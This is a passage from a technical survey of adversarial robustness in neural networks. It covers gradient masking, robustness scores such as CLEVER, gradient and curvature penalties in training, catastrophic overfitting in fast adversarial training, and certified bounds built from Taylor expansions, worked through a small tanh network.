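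Saturation has a similar effect, because the loss gradient shrinks as confidence rises. If we multiply all of a two-class network's scores by 100, its adversarial examples stay the same, but a margin of 0.2 becomes 20. 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, so the computed loss gradient is zero. But the margin and its gradient both grow 100-fold, so the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary doesn't change.

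Gradients can be zero even in networks with no defence against attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this in two ordinary image classifiers trained to read marked ballots. The networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and the study attributed the zero gradients to limited numerical precision. Using a different loss function in the attack solved the problem.

### Sampling gradients around the input

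One possible remedy is to look at gradients throughout a neighbourhood instead of at a single point. CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, works this way. Let M be the margin at x, and let L be the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient within distance R of x. By the mean value theorem, no perturbation smaller than

min(M/L, R)

can change the prediction to the rival class. Finding the true L is hard, so CLEVER computes the gradient at random points and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the maximum.

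With the staircase, every sampled gradient is almost certainly zero, so the network gets a high CLEVER robustness score. CLEVER is only meant for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. As the ramps get narrower, the true L grows, but the chance of sampling a point on a ramp falls towards zero. The estimate of L can therefore be too low, so the CLEVER score is not a guaranteed bound on robustness.

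In many dimensions, sampling can fail even without a staircase. The flat function can be extended to an image with 3,072 pixel values as 1 − 50 max(0, v·δ − 0.05), where v is a fixed direction of length 1. A step of 0.07 along v brings the margin to zero. But fewer than one in 10¹⁹⁰ of the perturbations with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.1 reach the steep part, because random directions are almost perpendicular to v. With R = 0.1, CLEVER would sample only zero gradients and return 0.1, which is too high. A larger R would let it detect this steep part, but not Goodfellow's narrow ramps.

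Random sampling can also miss the weaknesses of real classifiers. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found a small adversarial perturbation for about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. These fooled the network on only 2.6% of the images, even when they were up to five times as long as the adversarial perturbation. For an ImageNet classifier, random perturbations up to ten times as long succeeded on 2.5%. The team proved that the chance of random noise crossing a nearby flat decision boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, whereas the gradient points straight at the boundary. Without masking, one gradient can therefore be far more informative than thousands of random trials.

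Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied to Goodfellow that CLEVER is a tool for people who know how their network works. They can treat the staircase function that rounds the image as a straight line when computing the gradient, because rounding barely changes the image. Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. The CLEVER scores were somewhat lower than without the preprocessing, so masking no longer made the network appear more robust.

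This answers the staircase example, but only if the evaluator already knows where the masking is. Goodfellow had noted that numerical error can also cause masking, and that CLEVER gives no warning when it does.

On an unmasked tanh network for CIFAR-10, the average CLEVER scores were between a seventh and a quarter of the average distance at which a strong attack succeeded. A lower bound should be smaller than that distance, but comparing averages doesn't prove that the bound holds for any one image. Weng and colleagues also derived a version that uses the Hessian. It gave similar scores and has the same weakness, because it estimates the largest curvature from random samples.

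### How stronger evaluation exposed masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018. All nine claimed to resist attackers with full access to the network, though none offered a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some contained steps without a usable derivative, others added randomness, and others ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. (Athalye and colleagues call missing or incorrect gradients "shattered", which is a different use of the word from Balduzzi's.)

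They attacked each defence within the perturbation budget its designers had chosen, using gradients that took the defence into account. Six of the seven failed completely and the other partially. Without any additional adversarial training, four of them fell to 0% accuracy. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used forms of adversarial training. The better-known one, training on PGD attacks, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

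The study also lists warning signs, each of which is a result that shouldn't occur if the gradients are informative:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful, or an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified.

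The gradients may be unsound even when none of these signs appear, and Athalye and colleagues say that the list may not cover every case.

Evaluations have since become more standardised. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which runs several attacks with fixed settings. Its four main components, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), are two gradient attacks with different losses, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. A masked gradient is unlikely to defeat all four. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse under this stricter test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness.

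A standard set of attacks can miss a problem specific to one defence, so good practice also includes attacks designed for that defence and checks that each attack ran long enough. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied such tests to defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One defence resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against attacks that used substitute gradients or none. Another kept most of its accuracy under every test, and attacks using its true gradients were usually among the strongest, as expected without gradient masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) studied an object detector and found that direct attacks worked well while adversarial images made on other networks had no effect, which is also evidence against masking.

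Gradient masking remains a problem in newer systems. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes it in some settings of TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The review also describes it in defences that clean images with a diffusion model, where the usual software computed incorrect gradients. It found no single procedure that covers fixed networks, randomised networks, systems with several types of input and AI agents. Masking also comes in degrees, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues, so a test that looks only for zero gradients would miss much of it.

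### When the linear account works

This is consistent with the link that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between gradient norms and vulnerability. Ranking networks by gradient norm can still give the right order if the gradient underestimates the damage by a similar factor in each. Masking breaks this pattern because it shrinks the gradient without shrinking the damage, but their networks had no deliberate masking.

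Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured where the linear account fails. Let M be the margin and L the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts within the budget. Let D₁ be the actual fall after one step along the gradient, and D the largest fall that a PGD attack with many steps finds. They define

λ = M/L,  κ = (L − D₁)/L,  ρ = (D − D₁)/L.

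The margin after the attack, divided by L, is then λ + κ − 1 − ρ, and the image survives if this is positive. For a linear network, κ and ρ are both zero, so the image survives whenever λ exceeds 1. In the small tanh network, where the linear estimate wrongly predicted survival at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.14, λ is 1.05, κ is −0.12 and ρ is 0, so the result is −0.07.

Huang and colleagues measured these quantities for 42 pretrained image networks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, then lengthened the attack from 10 steps to 200 without changing the budget. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, kept 60.1% of its originally correct classifications after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. With the longer attack, that share fell by only 2.0 percentage points for DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, but by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 networks.

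The median ρ after 10 steps predicted well which networks would collapse (rank correlation 0.811), while the survival rate after the same number of steps did not (−0.006). In a sample of 600 perturbations, ρ closely tracked the damage from moving sideways from the original gradient direction. The gradient at the image therefore does not show harmful directions that appear only after the attacker has moved.

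A correct prediction of the total damage can also be a coincidence. In one transformer, Huang and colleagues selected images for which L was within 10% of the damage after 10 steps. Of these images, 91.7% survived 200 steps when κ and ρ were both small, but only 33.3% did when both were large. In the second group, a step along the gradient had done less damage than predicted, and other directions had added enough damage to bring the total close to the prediction.

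The linear account is therefore reliable when the budget is small enough for the gradient to stay nearly constant, the attack crosses few creases with large jumps, and nothing masks the gradient. The derivatives at x can't confirm any of these conditions. Comparing L with D₁ and D tests them, but only for attacks that someone has run.

### Token swaps in language models

Changes to text are hard to keep within a small budget. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a token can only change into another token, whose embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) is usually some distance away. The first-order estimate of the change in f from swapping a token with embedding e for one with embedding e′ is ∇f(e)·(e′ − e). As in attribution patching, one backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at every position, but the estimates may be inaccurate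 when the two embeddings are far apart.

Suppose the input to the small tanh network is one token with embedding (0.5, 0), and two possible replacements have embeddings (0.5, −1) and (3.5, −2). The gradient gives the same predicted change in output, −2.36, for both replacements. The actual change is −2.29 for the first and +0.35 for the second.

Researchers use these estimates for many harmless purposes. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), for example, estimates how much each token in an answer contributes to the score from a reward model, a network trained to grade answers.

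Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested how well gradients rank token swaps in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They were searching for short texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature, to learn what the feature represents. For 50 features, they recorded which swaps increased the activation and where the gradient had ranked them.

The 1,024 replacements that the gradient ranked highest make up only 0.4% of the vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Among them, a better rank hardly raised the chance of an improvement. The best-ranked tokens still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because a few of them produced large improvements. In a random sample from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among the better-ranked tokens. The gradient therefore gives some information about which swaps will help, but it can't reliably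 order the best candidates.

The gradient ranking also missed many good substitutions. When candidates came from the model's own next-token predictions, a large share of the substitutions that helped ranked near the middle by gradient, and some ranked near the bottom. The lowest-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. For 70% of 486 features, a search that combined gradients with the model's predictions found stronger activations than a search that used gradients alone.

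These results come from internal features of one small model, not from changes to its answers, so the linear estimate may be more or less accurate in other settings. But the large distance between embeddings affects any method that uses gradients to compare tokens. No token swap is small enough to guarantee that the linear estimate holds, so a small gradient is even weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images.

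## Training networks to have small gradients and small curvature

If the loss is nearly flat and nearly straight around an image, no small perturbation can raise it much. Training can aim for this directly by adding a penalty on one of the Taylor terms to the loss L. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, start from the inequality

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |∇L(x)·δ| + γ(ε, x),

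where γ(ε, x) is the size of the largest first-order remainder within the budget. The same inequality holds for a margin. In the small tanh network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.14, the gradient term is at most 0.440 and the largest remainder is 0.059, so the margin can fall by at most 0.500. The largest actual fall is 0.491. Most of it comes from the gradient, which was also the first term that researchers tried to penalise.

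### Penalties on the gradient

A gradient penalty changes the training objective to

L(x) + λ‖∇L(x)‖²,

where λ sets the strength. To update the weights, we have to differentiate the input gradient with respect to them, which means backpropagating through a backpropagation. Drucker and LeCun therefore called the method double backpropagation.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the gradient penalty as a defence on three datasets of small images of digits and letters. Their main attack was FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), which takes a single step of ε sign(∇L). The penalised networks resisted images made to fool other networks, usually better than adversarially trained networks did when ε was large. However, they remained vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients.

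Double backpropagation was also too slow for large networks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, replaced the exact gradient with a finite difference,

‖∇L(x)‖² ≈ [(L(x + hu) − L(x))/h]²,

where u is the unit vector along the gradient and h is a small step. Because they treat u as fixed when updating the weights, two ordinary backpropagations are enough. The difference also contains part of the remainder, so it penalises a loss that is flat at x but rises before x + hu.

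On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty took 5.2 hours, compared with 12.1 for adversarial training with seven-step attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, accuracy under attack was 81.5%, close to the 83.2% of a network trained adversarially for that budget. At 8/255 it was 41.3%, compared with 54.0% for adversarial training at 8/255. One would expect a larger gap at the larger budget, because the penalty acts mainly on the first-order term. On ImageNet, the network trained with the strongest penalty had the correct label among its top five predictions for 47% of images at 2/255, but only 4% at 8/255.

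Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later came much closer to matching the robustness of adversarial training on ImageNet. They penalised the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient in a Swin-B transformer and reached 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training with three-step attacks. Each training step took five passes through the network instead of eight.

The result depended on the activation function. With the same penalty, a ResNet-50 with GELU units reached 30.0% accuracy under attack, but one with ReLU units reached only 6.8% and misclassified most unaltered images too. Under adversarial training, the two differed by one percentage point. The input gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a change in the weights switches a unit on or off, and the derivative of the penalty doesn't reflect these jumps. A gradient penalty can still work with ReLU units, which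 Finlay and Oberman's networks also used.

### Penalties on curvature

To penalise all the curvature of the loss, one could add up the squared eigenvalues of its input Hessian H. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries, but estimating it well takes many Hessian-vector products. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a single direction instead. They take z to be the unit vector along sign(∇L), because the gradient tends to point where the curvature is high, and penalise

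‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖².

This method, called CURE, needs two backward passes, whereas a strong attack during training needs about ten. In the experiments, CURE training started from an ordinarily trained network and ran for 20 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network then kept 36.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 0% before CURE and 43.7% with adversarial training. On photographs of house numbers at 12/255, accuracy was 28.4% with CURE and 33% with adversarial training.

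Mustafa and colleagues penalise the gradient and the largest curvature of each margin rather than of the loss. They have to search for the most curved direction separately for every rival class, which takes 90 gradient-ascent steps per image with ten classes. On MNIST, adding the curvature term to the gradient penalty made no difference except at large budgets, where it helped. It also helped on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, but adversarial training did better there at small and medium budgets. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead trains with a proven upper limit on the curvature.

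### Penalties on the largest remainder

A curvature penalty leaves out the third and higher orders, whereas the remainder contains everything beyond the gradient. Qin and colleagues therefore minimise

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|∇L(x)·δ*|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest remainder. They search for δ* by gradient steps, as in an attack. On ImageNet two steps were enough, compared with 30 in their adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware.

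The last term is partly redundant, because a loss that is nearly linear in the input tends to have a small gradient. Suppose a network's output f is exactly linear and the loss is ½(f − y)². The first-order remainder of the loss is then ½(∇f·δ)², so if the remainder is small, ∇f·δ must be small too. Qin and colleagues prove similar limits for nonlinear networks, up to an approximation error, and for cross-entropy. Keeping the gradient term still improved their results on ImageNet.

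The table compares the main penalties with adversarial training from the same study or period. The networks and attacks differ between rows, so only the two accuracies within a row are comparable.

| Penalty | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Attack | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature (2018) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| Gradient (2019) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best of several attacks | 41.3% | 54.0% |
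| Remainder (2019) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD against every wrong class | 52.8% | 49.8% |
| Remainder (2019) | ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD | 47.0% | 39.7% |
| Gradient (2024) | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 51.6% | 56.1% |

Only the remainder penalty beat adversarial training, and its advantage disappeared at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255 on ImageNet, both methods had about 6% accuracy under attack, but accuracy on unaltered images was 51% with the penalty and 64% with adversarial training.

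These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Auto-ART* gives 70.7% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2023, which it treats as the state of the art in 2026. The robust CIFAR-10 networks compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 27% to 64% at the same budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, the best network in the comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues was a larger Swin transformer with adversarial training, which reached 59.6% at 4/255.

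### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training would take much less compute if one FGSM step could replace the multi-step attack. FGSM finds the worst perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball if the gradient is constant throughout the ball. But training can also lower the loss on FGSM examples by making the gradient vary within the ball. If the loss rises from 0.1 at x to 2 halfway along the step and falls back to 0.1 at the end, the training loss stays low because it is measured only at the end of the step.

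Networks do learn this trick, often suddenly, and this failure is called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in which accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

They tracked how linear the loss was with a measure called gradient alignment,

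cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

averaged over images and over random perturbations η within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and is near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. The alignment fell sharply at the moment of collapse. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty that grows as the alignment falls. It prevented the collapse even at large budgets and brought FGSM training close to training with ten-step attacks. But it has to differentiate input gradients with respect to the weights, so it brings back double backpropagation and gives up part of the saving.

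An earlier remedy was to start FGSM from a random point, which its inventors suggested worked by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by restricting PGD training to the corners of the budget, where every pixel changes by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was about the same (50.6% compared with 50.5%), so variety wasn't essential. They argued that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, which reduces the second-order error. Consistent with this, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.4% compared with 45.6%) when they stopped training before any collapse. Random starts stopped working at 10/255.

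Qin and colleagues had seen the same failure when they measured the remainder. Networks trained adversarially with one or two PGD steps had 0% accuracy under a strong attack and a largest remainder of around 10. With four or more steps, accuracy was about 46% and the largest remainder was around 0.1. When they used two steps to search for the largest remainder instead of the largest loss, accuracy was 44.5%. A weak search can therefore be enough if the training objective penalises the curvature that would make the search fail.

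### Later work on the collapse

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also penalises the remainder to prevent the collapse. Other remedies add stronger noise or adapt the step size to each image, according to *SORA* (2026), which proposes second-order attacks for fast training.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, shortly before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. This can't happen if the loss is linear over the step. Penalising these cases prevented the collapse.

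Other researchers describe what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. Both accounts are compatible with a loss of linearity, since they concern the features behind the change rather than the shape of the loss.

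*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives a more detailed record, with weights saved every 100 batches or more often. The training attack's direction began to diverge from a PGD attack's 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, and the cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over that period. This order of events supports the explanation based on linearity.

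Pan also suggests why training doesn't restore the lost robustness. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout the event. Moving from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimising the training loss therefore did almost nothing to push the weights back.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. Resetting works only with a training method that keeps the average robust, and it failed with plain FGSM training. Pan therefore combined it with penalties on the difference between the network's scores on clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did. With resets, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5% at 8/255, the best among the fast methods in Pan's comparison.

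### An expansion for ReLU networks

All these penalties require input gradients, either to compute the penalty or to search for a perturbation. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) avoids input gradients by replacing the Taylor series with an expansion designed for ReLU networks.

Let z be the vector of inputs to a layer of ReLU units. The layer outputs ½(z + |z|), where |z| is the vector of absolute values. Since z and |z| have the same length, a mirror reflection turns one into the other. In matrix form, |z| = (I − 2vvᵀ)z, where v is the unit vector along z − |z|. The layer's output is therefore

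ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z.

For z = (1, −3, −4), the vector v is (0, −0.6, −0.8), and the formula gives (1, 0, 0), as it should. Substituting it into every layer gives

f(x) = A_L(I − v_{L−1}v_{L−1}ᵀ)A_{L−1} ⋯ (I − v₁v₁ᵀ)A₁x,

where each A applies a layer's weights and offsets. As with the Jacobian of a residual network, we can multiply out the brackets. One term is the network with all its activation functions removed. The linear part of the remaining terms has rank at most L − 1, so it responds to at most L − 1 independent input directions.

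This expansion is exact at x, but it gives the wrong slope if we hold v fixed. If z in the example changes by (0, 0.8, −0.6), both negative units stay off and the true output doesn't change, but the formula with the old v passes on the whole change. The expansion is therefore not a more accurate Taylor series, and only experiments can show whether its directions matter for attacks.

Johnson and Rim tested this on a small convolutional network for MNIST, where the expansion gives seven directions out of 784. AutoAttack, limited to perturbations of up to 10% of each image's ℓ2 length, fooled the network on 28.0% of images. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven directions reduced the rate to 9.2%. Removing the part in seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%, but this is a weak baseline because random directions contain very little of any given perturbation.

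They calculate the change that each ReLU layer makes to its input, ReLU(z) − z, and pass it through the later layers, without their activation functions, to the output. They multiply the result by a random number between −1 and 1, add it to the class scores, and penalise the network if this weakens or changes its prediction. This requires extra forward calculations and the usual backward pass for the weights, but no derivative with respect to the input. An epoch took as long as an epoch of adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. Adversarial training with 40 steps took 8.7 times as long per epoch.

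The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with the budget as a share of the image's ℓ2 length.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Householder penalty | 3-step adversarial training | 40-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| 15% | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches adversarial training at budgets up to 2%, but ordinary training is only 0.4 percentage points behind at 2%, so there is little robustness to gain. The result at 10% is more informative, because there the penalty provides about three quarters of the improvement that 40-step training does. All the experiments used MNIST, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that the method would work on larger images.

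### What a successful penalty is evidence for

Adversarial training lowers the curvature of the loss, but the lower curvature could be a side effect of whatever makes the network robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed CURE partly to test this. Penalising curvature alone gave much of the robustness, so they concluded that lower curvature is a cause of robustness. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation across networks.

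However, CURE doesn't isolate one Taylor term. The Hessian of the loss contains the product of the score gradients with themselves, so penalizing curvature also shrinks those gradients. CURE also fell 4 to 7 percentage points short of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggested that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings might explain the gap.

Training can target the direction of the gradient, not only its size, to make a network more robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B network to concentrate its class-score gradients on the edges in each image, without penalising the gradients' length. The network kept 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 0% after ordinary training.

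A penalty can also appear to work by masking the gradient, for instance if the network scales down all its scores. Finlay and Oberman therefore included gradient-free attacks in their tests, as did Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for CURE. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the CURE network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Qin and colleagues later used a stronger attack that reduced a published CURE network's accuracy to 37.6%, so the original figures were somewhat too high, but most of the robustness was real.

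Even real insensitivity can be a fault, because some small changes to an image should change the answer. In *Training Image Derivatives*, Avrutskiy (2023) studied this by training a network to locate the corners of a cube in a picture. The correct derivatives are known for this task because one can calculate how the picture changes as the cube moves or turns. Training the network to match these derivatives, instead of making them all small, made it 25 times more accurate on clean images. In a version designed for robustness, the network learned to ignore irrelevant changes to the pixels while still responding to movements of the cube. There is no such formula for the correct derivatives with photographs of everyday objects.

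## Turning an expansion into a guaranteed bound

Small gradients and low curvature at the training images make a network harder to attack, but they don't prove that an attack on a new image x will fail. A certificate also requires a bound on the next-order derivative throughout the region around x, which can't be determined from the derivatives at x. This bound limits the size of the remainder, and subtracting the largest possible remainder from the truncated expansion of the margin gives a lower bound on the margin.

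### Bounds from the value, the gradient and the Hessian

Entesari and Fazlyab set out three bounds of this kind. Each combines information at x with a constant that holds throughout the region:

- The value bound uses the output at x and the Lipschitz constant L₀, which limits the slope.
- The gradient bound uses the output and gradient at x, and a constant L₁ that limits how fast the gradient can change. L₁ is therefore a limit on the curvature.
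- The Hessian bound uses the output, gradient and Hessian at x, and a constant L₂ that limits how fast the Hessian can change.

To derive them, let f be a margin with value M and gradient length g at x. Suppose we move from x in a straight line, and let r be the distance covered so far.

The margin never falls faster than L₀ per unit of distance. After a distance ε, it is therefore at least

M − L₀ε.

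If we know the gradient at x, we also know that the margin starts to fall at a rate of at most g. This rate can grow by at most L₁ per unit of distance, so at distance r it is at most g + L₁r. Adding up the fall from r = 0 to r = ε shows that the margin is at least

M − gε − ½L₁ε².

For the Hessian bound, let κ be the strongest downward curvature at x. This is the size of the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue, or zero if it has none. At distance r the downward curvature is at most κ + L₂r, so the rate of fall is at most g + κr + ½L₂r². The margin is then at least

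M − gε − ½κε² − ⅙L₂ε³.

The certified radius is the distance at which a bound reaches zero. For the value bound it is M/L₀. For the gradient bound, *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* gives the formula

(√(g² + 2L₁M) − g)/L₁.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the distance to an adversarial example by using the curvature measured at x in the same formula. Using a proven limit on the curvature instead gives a guaranteed bound on that distance.

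Extra information doesn't always improve the result, because each bound brings in a new worst-case constant. Comparing the formulas shows that the gradient bound beats the value bound for

ε < 2(L₀ − g)/L₁,

and the Hessian bound beats the gradient bound for

ε < 3(L₁ − κ)/L₂.

The gradient at x is thus most useful when the network is much less steep at x than at its steepest point, and the Hessian is most useful when the network is much less curved at x than at its most curved point. Computing the Hessian bound produces all the numbers needed for the other two, so Entesari and Fazlyab calculate all three and keep the best.

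### Certified radii for the small network

We can find all three constants by hand for the network f(x₁, x₂) = 2 tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂). The slope of tanh is at most 1, so unit A contributes at most 2 × (1, 1) to the gradient and unit B at most (−1, 1). These vectors are perpendicular and have lengths √8 and √2, so L₀ = √(8 + 2) = √10 ≈ 3.162.

The Hessian's eigenvalue along (1, 1) is four times the second derivative of tanh at unit A. That derivative never exceeds 0.770 in absolute value, so L₁ = 3.079. Unit B produces only half as much curvature. The third derivative of tanh is at most 2 in absolute value, and a step of length 1 changes unit A's input by at most √2, so L₂ = 4 × 2 × √2 = 11.31.

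At (0.5, 0) the margin is 0.462, the gradient has length 2.487 and the downward curvature is 2.907. The table lists the resulting certified radii alongside the true distance and the linear estimate.

| Method | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Value bound | 0.146 | 0.103 |
| Gradient bound | 0.168 | 0.130 |
| Hessian bound | 0.166 | 0.128 |
| True distance | 0.174 | 0.132 |
| Linear estimate, no guarantee | 0.186 | 0.147 |

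The linear estimate is larger than the true distance, so it can't serve as a certificate. The gradient bound certifies 97% of the true ℓ2 distance.

The Hessian bound is slightly weaker than the gradient bound here, although it uses more information. The downward curvature at x is 94% of the limit L₁, so replacing the limit with the actual value raises the guaranteed margin by only 0.0024 at a distance of 0.168. The cubic term lowers it by 0.0090, because it allows for curvature growing as fast as L₂ permits, whereas the curvature of unit A shrinks as the attack moves its input towards zero. For this network, the gradient bound is tighter than the value bound at any distance below 0.439, but the Hessian bound is tighter than the gradient bound only below 0.046.

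The Hessian bound also loses some accuracy by adding the worst case of the gradient term to the worst case of the curvature term. The gradient points along (0.786, 2.359) but the downward curvature is strongest along (1, 1), so no single step reaches both worst cases. Minimising the whole cubic expression over all directions instead raises the certified radius to 0.169, just above the gradient bound's. Entesari and Fazlyab found that such exact calculations gained too little in their experiments to justify the extra computation.

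The ℓ∞ radii come from the same ℓ2 constants. A corner of an ℓ∞ budget in n dimensions lies √n × ε from the centre, so the value bound's loss grows by a factor of √n, the gradient bound's quadratic term by n, and the Hessian bound's cubic term by n√n. These factors are small for two inputs, but for a 32 × 32 colour image they are 55, 3,072 and 170,000. A certificate designed for ℓ2 attacks therefore guarantees little against ℓ∞ attacks on images.

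We can also use a limit on curvature to prove that an attack succeeds. If we step directly against the gradient, the margin is at most M − gε + ½L₁ε², which reaches zero at ε = 0.214 in the small network. From the gradient and L₁, we therefore know that the true distance is between 0.168 and 0.214.

### Composing the constants layer by layer

For a large network, nobody can search the whole input region for the steepest or most curved point. Instead, researchers find a constant for each layer and combine them. For two functions in sequence, h(x) = F(a(x)), the product rule given by Luo and colleagues is

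L₀(h) ≤ L₀(F) L₀(a).

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. In the small network, this factor is at most √2 for the first matrix, 1 for tanh, and √5 for the output weights. Their product is √10, which is the network's exact Lipschitz constant.

The corresponding rule for curvature in *Compositional Curvature Bounds* is

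L₁(h) ≤ L₁(F) L₀(a)² + L₀(F) L₁(a).

The term L₁(F) L₀(a)² covers curvature that arises in F. L₀(a) is squared because two input changes both pass through a before F combines them. The other term covers curvature that arises before F and is then magnified by it. Entesari and Fazlyab's rule for L₂ follows the Faà di Bruno formula for third derivatives, with a bound in place of each derivative. It treats each unit of a layer separately, so it contains sums over units.

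These rules reproduce all three constants of the small network exactly, but only because it has a single hidden layer with perpendicular weight vectors. In a deep network, the rules are based on the case where the change in every layer's input points in the direction that the layer stretches most, and every unit is at its steepest. This rarely happens in all layers at once, and the overestimates multiply from layer to layer. If each layer's constant is 20% too high, then after ten layers the limit on a unit's sensitivity to the input is about 6 times too high. The curvature rule squares this limit and the rule for L₂ cubes it, so their terms for that unit can be about 38 and 237 times too high.

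Sharifi and Fazlyab reduce this looseness by splitting each activation function into a line and a remainder. For tanh they write

tanh(z) = z/2 + (tanh(z) − z/2).

The bracket has slopes between −½ and ½, so its Lipschitz constant is ½. The linear halves of successive layers multiply into a single matrix, whose norm reflects any cancellation between the layers. In a two-layer example with two hidden units, this split lowered the bound on the slope from 6.22 to 6.09, and the best possible split lowered it to 5.96.

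The constants also shrink if they only have to hold near x. Sharifi and Fazlyab first calculate the range of inputs each unit can receive, then take the largest slope and curvature within that range. In the small network, an ℓ2 budget of 0.16 keeps both units' inputs above 0.27, where the slope of tanh is at most 0.929. The Lipschitz constant falls to 2.94, and the value bound certifies 0.157 instead of 0.146. The curvature limit stays the same because the range still includes the point where tanh is most curved.

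*Compositional Curvature Bounds* uses a different local Lipschitz constant, in which one of the two points being compared is fixed at x. This is enough because a certificate compares the output at x only with outputs at other points. For a tanh unit whose input at x is 2, fixing that point lowers the constant from 1 to 0.582.

### A certificate that can be exact

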